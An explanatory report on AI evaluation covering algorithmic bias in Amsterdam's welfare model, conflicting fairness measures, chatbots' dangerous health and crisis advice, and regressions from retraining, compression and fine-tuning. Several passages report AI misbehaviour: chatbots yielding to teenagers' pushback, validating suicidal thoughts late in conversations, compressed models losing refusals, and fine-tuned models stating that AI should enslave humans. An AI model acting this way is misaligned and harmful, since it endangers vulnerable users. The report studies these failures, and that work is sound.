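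The bias became visible only when the researchers compared the scores with a different outcome, patients' health. They calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a target that combined predicted cost with predicted chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. Recorded illness is also an imperfect target, because people who rarely see a doctor get fewer diagnoses.

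### Amsterdam's Smart Check

A developer who checks for bias before release can still get a different result in live use. Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to take over from caseworkers the job of deciding which welfare applications needed investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses results that the city shared with the newsroom. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the project's history.

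The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 features of an application, such as assets and previous benefits, and the city deliberately left out gender, nationality and age. The city compared the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged as its main test of fairness. It ran the same test on its caseworkers and found that they had biases of their own.

The first model was biased against people with a migration background, so the city reweighted the training data. Among past applicants who had warranted investigation, it gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. It did the reverse among applicants who had not warranted investigation. In tests, this largely removed the difference by nationality.

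| | Nationality: wrongly flagged more often | Gender: wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in tests | About equal | Men, much as before |
| Reweighted model, in the live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Before the pilot results came in, *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The 2023 pilot covered nearly 1,600 real applications. Besides the reversed bias, the model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding the applications that needed investigation. The city stopped the pilot that November and went back to its caseworkers.

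The model's threshold for flagging was probably too low because more than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. This would explain part of the failure, but Lighthouse Reports finds the reversal harder to explain.

Chance may have contributed to the 22% difference. If half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of them, it wrongly flagged about 12.3% of the men. With 800 people in each group, that gap of 2.7 points is smaller than the margin of error of about 3.4 points. These shares are illustrative, but they suggest why the project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted perhaps 12 more months of testing. He acknowledged that the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating.

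### Fairness measures that conflict

Whether the first Smart Check model was biased against non-Dutch applicants also depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False alarm rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

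The last row favours non-Dutch applicants, while the others favour Dutch ones. These figures imply an overall accuracy of about 60% for Dutch and 58% for non-Dutch applicants, so an accuracy check would have shown almost no difference between the groups.

The conflict between such measures follows from arithmetic. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who really warrant investigation. Let d be the share of those people whom the model flags, f the false alarm rate and v the share of flags that are right. Right flags make up p · d of the group and wrong flags (1 − p) · f, so v = p · d / (p · d + (1 − p) · f). Rearranging gives

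f = d · p/(1 − p) · (1 − v)/v.

Suppose a model catches 80% of the real cases in each of two groups, and half of its flags are right in both. If the base rates are 10% and 20%, the false alarm rates must be 8.9% and 20%. An operator can make any two of the detection rate, the share of flags that are right and the false alarm rate equal across the groups. All three can be equal only if the base rates match, the model makes no false alarms, or it never catches a real case.

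The formula rules out full equality on every measure, but a poor model can still improve on several at once. It therefore does not support Lighthouse Reports' claim that reducing one kind of bias is mathematically guaranteed to increase another. In Amsterdam, though, reweighting did widen the gap in the share of flags that were wrong.

The base rates may be biased. Lighthouse Reports' figures imply that the city's labels marked 47% of the Dutch and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants as warranting investigation. The labels depended on staff judgement, and the city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If staff judged migrants more harshly, part of the apparent trade-off comes from the labels.

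Each measure has critics. Amsterdam wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it compared the share of all applicants in each group that the model wrongly flagged. It rejected comparing the share of flags that were wrong, which it saw as mostly a measure of efficiency. Defenders of that measure can reply that a flag should be equally likely to be correct for every group. The city's measure also made the problem look smaller. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged at 1.3 times the rate of Dutch applicants, but the ratio was 1.7 among people who did not warrant investigation.

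Kusner and Loftus (2020), in an essay reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, object to several other measures of fairness. Equal selection rates make little sense where behaviour really differs, as with arrests of men and women for violent crime. Giving loans at equal rates to those who would repay ignores the possibility that discrimination by employers made some people less able to repay. Treating similar people alike requires a definition of "similar", and past discrimination may distort the data that definition relies on.

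One way to test for bias is to ask whether the decision would have been the same if the person had belonged to another group. Answering that requires a model of how group membership affects everything else about a person, and many such models can fit the same data. Changing the name on a form is a simple version of the test, but it may understate discrimination because few aspects of ethnicity are as easy to change as a name.

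### Groups that are unrecorded or too small

After release, an operator often does not know who belongs to which group. Leaving group membership out of the data does not prevent bias, as Smart Check showed, but it makes bias harder to measure. Models can also infer group membership from other details. Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network, and several models then favoured candidates from historically Black colleges.

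Operators can also overlook a group, as Amsterdam did with parents. Lighthouse Reports found that the model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that reweighting by nationality had widened the gap.

*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) tests a tool that searches for possible bias without demographic data. It applies the tool to an algorithm that a Dutch agency used in checks on students from 2012 to 2023 and that contributed to indirect discrimination. Such a search can suggest where to look, but someone still has to find out who the affected people are and whether the difference in their treatment is justified.

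Even when the records are complete, rates measured on small groups are imprecise. The margin of error for a rate r measured on n people is roughly 1.96 · √(r(1 − r)/n). The smallest group in the mortgage audit had 44 pairs, so a denial rate near 50% would have a margin of about 15 points. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, warned that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postal codes. Dividing the pilot's 1,600 applicants by five yes-or-no characteristics would produce 32 groups, averaging 50 people each. In a group that size, a rate of 15% has a margin of about 10 points.

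Measuring error rates also requires outcomes, which operators may never observe for people the system did not flag. Paired tests avoid these obstacles because the tester assigns the group and can create as many cases as the budget allows. But they only measure behaviour on the tester's prompts, and adding a few paragraphs about the employer changed the result in Karvonen and Marks's experiments.

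## How often do chatbots give dangerous health and crisis advice?

Published rates of dangerous advice from chatbots range from under 3% to about half. Much of this variation comes from which questions the researchers asked and what they counted as dangerous. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) describes an audit in which experts found problems in 49.6% of answers, but the questions came from topics that attract misinformation, such as stem cells and athletic performance. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) reports that Draelos and colleagues rated 5% to 13% of answers unsafe on 222 questions from patients. Both studies tested chatbots that are now old.

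### Severe errors in real consultation cases

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care. It has 100 cases in 10 specialties, reworked to hide the patients' identities. Each case has ten variants, with changes to details that should not affect the advice. Language models proposed things a doctor might do in each case, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, which the researchers condensed into 4,249 possible actions. Three doctors rated every action, giving 12,747 ratings.

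The doctors rated each action from 1 to 9. A 9 means that leaving the action out could cause severe harm, and a 1 means that taking it could cause severe harm. Ratings of 8 and 2 mean moderate harm, 7 and 3 mean mild harm, and 4 to 6 are for actions that are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors rated it as severe. A model judge (a language model used as a grader) then compares each answer with the list of actions. It agreed with doctors about as closely as doctors agreed with one another.

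The 2026 revision of the study covers 20 recent language models and four clinical tools. Their answers could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools, which search medical sources before they answer, had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

Some recommendations were harmful. One patient with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of an immunotherapy drug. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring the patient to an allergist, while Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead with a slower infusion after giving other drugs first. More often, though, the models gave sensible advice that left out something essential. Such omissions are hard to notice for a reader who doesn't already know what the advice should include.

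Omissions dominate partly because of how the test is scored. It expects a complete plan, including counselling and follow-up, which a model may not treat as part of its task. The judge also often counts an action as missing when the answer only implies it. But *Cura 1T* (2026), which describes the training of a medical model, reports that most of its base model's failures on another health test were also omissions.

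Wu and colleagues also scored a hypothetical doctor who does nothing, and found that this would risk severe harm in 37% of cases. All of that harm would come from omissions, so 37% of cases have at least one action that is severely harmful to omit. If four-fifths of the worst model's severe failures were omissions, it left out such an action in about 20% of all cases, or roughly half of that 37%. Every model still did better than doing nothing, which matters where specialists are scarce.

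Ordinary medical exams are not a good substitute for this kind of test. The first version of the study, from December 2025, found only a moderate correlation between safety scores and scores on standard benchmarks.

A model's error rate also differs from that of the people who use it. In a randomised study in the 2026 revision, 101 generalist doctors each wrote plans for six cases. They had no AI for two, GPT-5.4 for two, and any resource they liked for two. Access to AI improved their plans, but they left out many appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested, and they still scored below the leading models working alone. Members of the public may gain less. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 1,298 people in the UK and concludes that they were better off with online searches or their own judgement than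 with the models, even though the models did well on medical benchmarks.

Wu and colleagues warn against reading their percentages as rates of real harm. Each case had puzzled a primary care doctor, and the scoring assumes that someone follows the answer as if it were complete.

### ChatGPT Health and missed emergencies

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions from the public. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested whether it could judge how urgently a patient needs care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with symptoms only and one with measurements such as blood tests, making 60 vignettes. They ran each vignette under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend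 or relative had played the symptoms down or up, for a total of 960 responses.

Half of the vignettes had a single correct level of urgency. Accuracy on these was worst at both ends of the scale:

| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Direction of the errors at the extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | Too urgent |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | |
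| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | Not urgent enough |

In the study's best-known result, 33 of 64 emergency responses (51.6%) recommended less urgent care than the patient needed, an error known as under-triage. Those 64 responses came from only four vignettes covering two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In that case, ChatGPT Health noted a sign of failing breathing but discounted it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

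The researchers separately tested four textbook emergencies, such as stroke and anaphylaxis, and found no under-triage in 128 responses. Adding these to the original 64 responses would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. The rate depends so heavily on which emergencies the testers choose that neither figure estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general. *AcuityBench* (2026) found a smaller effect of case selection in another triage test, where removing one source of cases changed individual models' accuracy by up to 13.5 percentage points.

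Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, object to the way the original study asked for answers. Its prompt required one of four letters and ruled out clarifying questions. They gave the 60 vignettes, in their basic form, to six other models and varied the format. On the four emergency vignettes, the results were:

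| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with explanation | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 20.8% |

Two model judges converted the free-text answers to the four-level scale. Every answer they marked as under-triage fell in the "24–48 hours" category. Many of these answers told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high. The scale has no level for "today", so the judges had to round this advice up or down. A doctor who checked two of the answers considered them safe and appropriate.

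The reply does not show that free text is always better or always worse. In an earlier experiment by the same team, using a different asthma vignette, three models recommended emergency care in at most 24% of attempts when they had to pick a letter, and in every attempt when they could write freely. An earlier version of the reply argued that natural conversation corrects triage errors, but the revised version drops that claim.

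Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so they cannot explain its errors. Five of these errors were in the ketoacidosis case with blood test results, a case that the six models they tested got right in every format. But they show that 52% is not a stable rate for chatbots, and that part of the asthma result reflects doctors' disagreement about the right answer.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that ChatGPT Health was inconsistent in showing patients with suicidal thoughts a banner that links to a crisis line. For one such patient, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the case gave only symptoms, and in none when it also included normal lab results. Ten of the 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts never produced the banner. It appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for those who had. Lab results should not determine whether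 a suicidal person sees a crisis line, though the exam-style prompt may have affected these findings.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found a lower rate of under-triage across a broader set of emergencies. It used 112 invented psychiatric cases, 28 of them emergencies. In 23 of 415 responses to emergencies, or 5.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%), the chatbot rated the case as less urgent than it was. Free-text answers gave a similar result. Unlike ChatGPT Health, the chatbots were most accurate on emergencies, and 97% of all errors were too cautious. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies also tended to recommend urgent care more often in cases that did not need it.

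All 23 missed emergencies came with a "high" confidence rating, so an operator could not have found them by looking for low-confidence answers. Overall accuracy was also a poor guide to performance on emergencies. The newer of two Gemini Pro models scored 25 points higher overall than the older one but 3.6 points lower on emergencies, though that drop amounts to a single case and may be due to chance.

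### Reliability over repeated tries

The tests so far mostly report how often a single answer is acceptable. HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations with scoring criteria written by doctors, also has a worst-of-k measure. The tester gets k answers to each question, keeps the lowest score, and averages those scores across questions. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that leading models' worst-case scores fell by a third.

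If answers are simply acceptable or not, and question i gets an acceptable answer with probability p_i, worst-of-k is the average of p_i^k, assuming independent tries. Here are three invented chatbots, each with 95% acceptable answers:

| Tries (k) | Every question succeeds 95% of the time | 90% of questions succeed 99% of the time, the rest 59% | 5% of questions always fail, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
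| 1 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 4 | 81.5% | 87.7% | 95.0% |
| 16 | 44.0% | 76.6% | 95.0% |

A question picked at random has the same 5% chance of getting a bad answer from any of the three chatbots. The first chatbot's low figure of 44% therefore means that its failures are spread over more questions, not that it harms more people. The third chatbot's failures are easier to find and may be easier to fix, but the people who ask those questions get bad advice every time.

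A chatbot's performance over repeated tries matters most to people who keep returning to the same problem. *Bridging the Knowledge-Action Gap by Evaluating LLMs in Dynamic Dental Clinical Scenarios* (2026) found that every model's worst-of-k score, its lowest score across k tries, fell as k rose from 1 to 10. The drop was smallest on multiple-choice questions and steepest in multi-turn conversations, where a model can fail to ask for a fact or lose track of one.

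### How many people, and how many bad replies?

An operator cannot learn from test cases how many users are in danger. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives estimates from live use. The post does not state how many users ChatGPT had, so the last column below assumes 800 million a week, roughly the number reported at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per 100 million users | People at 800 million users |
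|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 70,000 | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 150,000 | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 150,000 | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so adding them together would count some people twice. The estimates are also sensitive to detection errors. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of ordinary messages would produce about twice as many false alarms as there are real cases.

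These figures describe users, and a person who shows signs of suicidal intent may well get a good reply. Estimating how many people get a bad one also requires the failure rate in such conversations. OpenAI reports that updates cut the rate of replies that fell short of its standards on suicide and self-harm by about 65%, but it does not report the rate itself. If each of the 1.2 million people had one relevant exchange a week, a fall from 10% to 3.5% would still leave 42,000 people a week with an inadequate reply, while a fall from 1% to 0.35% would leave 4,200.

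On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards 91% of the time, so 9% of its replies fell short. That 9% should not be applied to real users, because OpenAI made the test much harder than normal traffic. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI built the new tests around cases that existing models handled badly.

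Testing on difficult cases makes sense because relevant conversations are rare, so a random sample of traffic would contain few of them and even fewer failures. A test that a model almost always passes also cannot show whether the next model is better. But selecting cases the old model found difficult lowers its score, which exaggerates the next model's improvement. On the psychosis and mania test, the share of inadequate replies fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of almost 90%, while OpenAI estimated a 65% reduction in challenging conversations from live traffic. For suicide and self-harm, the reductions on the test and in live traffic were about the same.

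Even the standard is uncertain. Pairs of clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

### Why long conversations are riskier

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned intent, but many messages later give an answer that broke its rules.

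Longer conversations would be more likely to contain a harmful reply even if the safeguards never weakened. If each reply in a crisis conversation has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, a conversation with 10 replies has a 9.6% chance of containing at least one harmful reply, and one with 100 replies has a 63% chance. To show that safeguards have weakened, a tester has to compare the failure rate per reply early and late in conversations.

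OpenAI says that parts of the model's safety training degrade as a conversation gets longer. A plausible reason is that a language model bases each reply on all the text before it, so a long, intimate conversation can outweigh what the model learned from shorter examples. Warning signs may also be spread over many messages, so that a late request seems harmless when checked on its own.

Chatbots can also become less safe when users disagree with them. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 simulated conversations with teenagers. When the teenager disagreed with an answer, the rate at which chatbots broke safe limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points. This happened with more than 80% of the chatbots when they had no instructions about talking to teenagers.

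Newer models still sometimes fail late in a conversation. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes a run in which four chatbots received the same opening message from a simulated suicidal girl. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 recognised the risk in their first reply. At turn 10, Gemini 3.1 Pro offered distractions and no crisis resources. At turn 20, Grok 4.3 gave crisis lines but also validated the girl's suicidal thoughts. A test of only the first reply would have missed both failures, though a single run cannot show how common they are.

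OpenAI reported in an October 2025 post that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. OpenAI did not specify in the post whether the figure refers to whole conversations or individual replies. Reliability in over 95% of conversations would be a much better result.

OpenAI made a larger change in May 2026. According to its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), the company trained ChatGPT to give more weight to earlier warning signs. It also added safety summaries, which are short notes that a separate model writes about serious risks in earlier conversations. ChatGPT keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them in later chats only when a serious concern arises.

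In OpenAI's tests, safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% across several conversations. These gains are hard to interpret without the starting rates, since a rise from 20% to 30% and one from 60% to 90% are both improvements of 50%. There is still little evidence from outside OpenAI that such a design can work. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) found no significant decline for a different safety system between conversations of up to 10 turns and those of 11 to 18, but people in distress can write for far longer.

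In 2026 OpenAI also added a way for ChatGPT to contact someone the user trusts, but Chatterjee (2026) reported in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that a person in crisis might struggle to set it up. That August, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens and promised that it would notify parents about dangerous chats. For Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's. The parents' accounts received no alerts.

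## How does a system's behaviour get worse without anyone intending it?

Most regressions begin with a sensible decision, such as retraining on newer data or shrinking a model to save money. Behaviour can also get worse when nobody touches the system, because the conditions it operates in have changed.

### Retraining swaps old mistakes for new ones

Suppose a public agency retrains its benefits chatbot and tests both versions on the same 1,000 questions:

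| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Suppose a model scores 90% both before and after an update, but 50 answers that were right are now wrong (negative flips) and 50 that were wrong are now right (positive flips). The change in accuracy equals the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate, so the score stays the same whenever the two rates are equal, however many answers change. Users may hardly notice 50 new mistakes spread over many topics, but if all 50 are on questions about children who split their time between two homes, those families have lost a service that used to work.

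*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all test cases that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. In its experiments, two copies of an image classifier, trained from different random starting weights, both reached 78.3% accuracy but differed on 10.4% of the test images. Replacing one with the other would therefore give a negative flip rate of about 5.2%. Replacing AlexNet, an early network, with a far more accurate one still gave a negative flip rate of about 3%.

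To judge whether a rate is high, it helps to know what two unrelated models would produce. If their errors were independent, the expected rate would be

(1 − E_old) · E_new,

where E is the error rate. For the chatbot this is 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%, so a rate of 5% is a little over half of what chance would give. In Yan and colleagues' main experiment the rate was 6.44%, about 30% of the chance level, because models trained on the same data tend to find the same images difficult.

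Updates to language models follow the same pattern. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive releases of small open models. Going from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points on 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. Yet the new model got 365 of the 1,245 questions that the old model had answered correctly wrong. One of them asked for the loudest animal on Earth, and the answer changed from the blue whale to the howler monkey. Sheng and Lu report a regression rate of 29.3%, which is the share of the old model's correct answers that became wrong. Yan and colleagues' definition divides by all 3,000 questions instead, which gives 12.2%.

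Some of those lost answers were probably lucky guesses. The old model got only 41.5% of the questions right, and flips were concentrated among its low-confidence answers. On grade-school arithmetic, where the old model was right far more often, the same update lost only 2.6% of its correct answers. But low confidence predicted flips poorly on programming tasks, so guessing can't explain all of them.

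Retraining can raise a model's accuracy while making its correct answers more fragile. In *Alteron*, Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026) retrained a text classifier and raised its accuracy from 46% to 73%. They then added spaces to the texts that both versions had classified correctly. The original version still classified 69% of these texts correctly, but the retrained version classified only 45% correctly.

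### What it costs to keep the old answers

Yan and colleagues tried to reduce negative flips by giving extra weight in training to examples that the old model got right. The negative flip rate fell slightly on one set of images but rose from 7.8% to 11.1% on another.

Their better method, focal distillation, trains the new model to imitate the old one, mainly where the old one was right. It adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

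Σ (α + β · c_i) · D_i, summed over the training examples.

Here D_i is the distance between the two models' outputs on example i, and c_i is 1 if the old model got it right and 0 otherwise. With α = 1 and β = 5, matching the old model's output counts six times as much on examples it got right as on examples it got wrong. The negative flip rate fell from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose from 30.3% to 30.5%. Averaging the outputs of 16 networks in both the old and new systems cut the negative flip rate further, to 1.70%, but the system then has about 16 times as many weights to run.

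Focal distillation helped much less when the new model had to learn additional categories, cutting the rate only from 8.1% to 7.1%. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains that adding categories shrinks the margins between neighbouring ones, so a slight shift in a boundary can make a previously correct answer wrong. Protecting the old categories may leave the model worse at the new ones.

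For language models, *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes an adapter, a small set of extra weights for one task. Training pulls the adapted new model towards an ordinary version of the new model where it predicts the next token correctly, and towards the old model where it doesn't. Updating from Llama 1 to Llama 2 had left accuracy on the HellaSwag continuation test near 73%, but 10.3% of answers had changed from right to wrong (negative flips). The method cut these flips by about 40% and raised accuracy to 79.5%, perhaps because the adapter combined what both models had learned.

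The adapter helped little when one version was much better than the other. On mathematics problems, the update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 raised accuracy from 3% to 30%. The adapter then reduced flips by only 2% and lowered accuracy to 27%. Echterhoff and colleagues also warn that training the new model to imitate the old one may pass on the old model's biases, but they did not test this.

An operator could instead keep both models and send risky requests to the old one. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of requests on three combinations of update and task, and only one showed a clear net gain. Sending requests to the old model fixes some negative flips but also loses some of the new model's correct answers.

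### Same training, same score, different behaviour

The two image classifiers with equal scores are an example of underspecification, where a training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on the test data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argue that these models can behave very differently in use, and that the choice among them may depend only on the random seed. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights.

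A toy example shows how a random seed can affect one subgroup. Suppose a skin classifier computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and reports disease if it is above 0.5. The input x₁ is 1 if a patch has an irregular border, and x₂ is 1 if it is red. The training images all show light skin, on which diseased patches have both signs and healthy ones have neither.

Any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit these images perfectly. Because the two inputs are always equal, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them keeps its random starting value. One run may end with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and another with 0.3 and 0.7. Both models score 100% on test images like those in training. Redness may not show on dark skin, in which case x₂ is 0. The first model then gives a diseased patch a score of 0.7 and finds the disease, while the second gives it 0.3 and misses it.

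D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. The standard deviation of the classifiers' accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test images and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated copies of those images. They also trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease. The copies' performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test.

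The evidence about skin type is weaker. Among ten copies of a model for skin conditions, accuracy on type IV skin, a moderate brown, varied more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03). There was no such sign in accuracy on the other three skin types tested. With four tests, at least one result this extreme would occur by chance about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues call the finding exploratory.

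A shortcut that helps a model fit its training data, such as recognising a collapsed lung by its chest drain, should appear in every trained copy, whatever the random seed, whereas failures caused by underspecification vary between copies. A developer can therefore train several copies with different seeds and compare them on the subgroups that matter. If they all fail, the data or the method is probably at fault. The developer can choose a better copy if only some fail, but the failure may return when the model is retrained.

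### Compression changes answers while the score holds

Operators often compress a model before release to make it cheaper to run. A common method is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) tested six quantization schemes on seven tasks. Accuracy changed by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

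Compression corrects almost as many answers as it spoils because of differences in margin, the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. Compression adds small errors that can reverse a narrow margin but rarely a wide one, and wrong answers tend to have narrower margins. When Dutta and colleagues compressed Llama 2 70B to 4 bits, 5.0% of its correct answers and 13.2% of its incorrect answers on a broad knowledge test changed.

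Suppose such a model initially answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. It then gets 5% of those, or 30, wrong. Of the 400 answers that were already wrong, about 53 change, and if half of those become correct, the model gains about 26. Accuracy falls by only about 0.4 points, although about 56 answers have switched between right and wrong.

Compression may also make longer written answers worse, so its effects may go beyond these flips, which could be considered trivial because the model was nearly undecided anyway. When Dutta and colleagues compared longer answers, a model judge scored the 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B at 7.0 out of 10, against 7.4 for the original. However, the test had only 80 questions, and compression seemed to improve some smaller models, which is probably noise.

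Small changes matter more in long replies because each token affects the ones after it. Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, examined 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models. For each position in a text, total variation measures how far the copy's probabilities have moved:

TV = ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|, summed over all tokens v,

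where p and q are the probabilities that the original and the copy give to each token. The share of positions at which the most likely token changed was close to the average TV, with a median ratio of 1.05. At a TV of 4%, then, roughly one choice in 25 changes. If such changes were independent, a 100-token reply would have less than a 2% chance of escaping all of them, although many would only replace one suitable word with another.

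Compressing a model can make it less safe without lowering the quality of its text. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 compressed versions of six small models with their originals. In nine of them, text quality held steady or improved while the rate of refusing harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The largest drop was in a version of Llama 3.2 1B, whose quality score rose by 8 points. The largest models tested had about 7 billion weights, so these results may not carry over to the much larger models behind commercial chatbots.

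The compression method matters too. Seven of those nine cases came from two 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, while a third, Q4_K_M, changed refusal rates by less than 3 points. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, compression to 8 bits caused only one of 16 flagged regressions. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) describes an audit of 66 compressed models in which no method was consistently safest. It also notes that refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of a reply, which may be why a small disturbance sometimes turns a refusal into an answer.

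The damage may be uneven across users. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) found that nearly all the methods it tested made models less safe on non-English prompts, especially Korean ones. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) found that flips towards and away from biased answers nearly balanced overall, but not always within one model. In one compressed model, about 41% of answers to questions about pansexual people flipped, mostly towards less biased answers, though there were only 32 such questions. An overall average could hide a shift towards more biased answers just as easily.

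### Narrow fine-tuning can change unrelated behaviour

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, usually to improve it at one job. The same weights also serve its other jobs. Let g_A be the gradient of the loss on the new job, meaning the direction in which changing the weights raises that loss fastest, and g_B the same for some other job. A training step of size η moves the weights by −η · g_A, so the loss on the other job changes by approximately

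−η · (g_A · g_B).

If the gradients for the two jobs point in broadly opposite directions, their dot product is negative and training on one job makes the system worse at the other. Training does not correct this unless the examples include the other job.

Fine-tuning a model on harmless examples can make it more likely to give harmful answers. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned a small Llama 2 chat model on a standard set of ordinary instructions and answers. Its rate of harmful answers to harmful requests rose from 0.3% to about 16%.

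In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of selected questions that had nothing to do with code. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no harmful or hostile answers to those questions.

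The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, even though the assistant's code was the same, so the insecure code alone does not explain the result. A plausible explanation is that the original examples strengthened a general tendency to act with bad intent, which fitted the data as well as a narrow habit of writing unsafe code.

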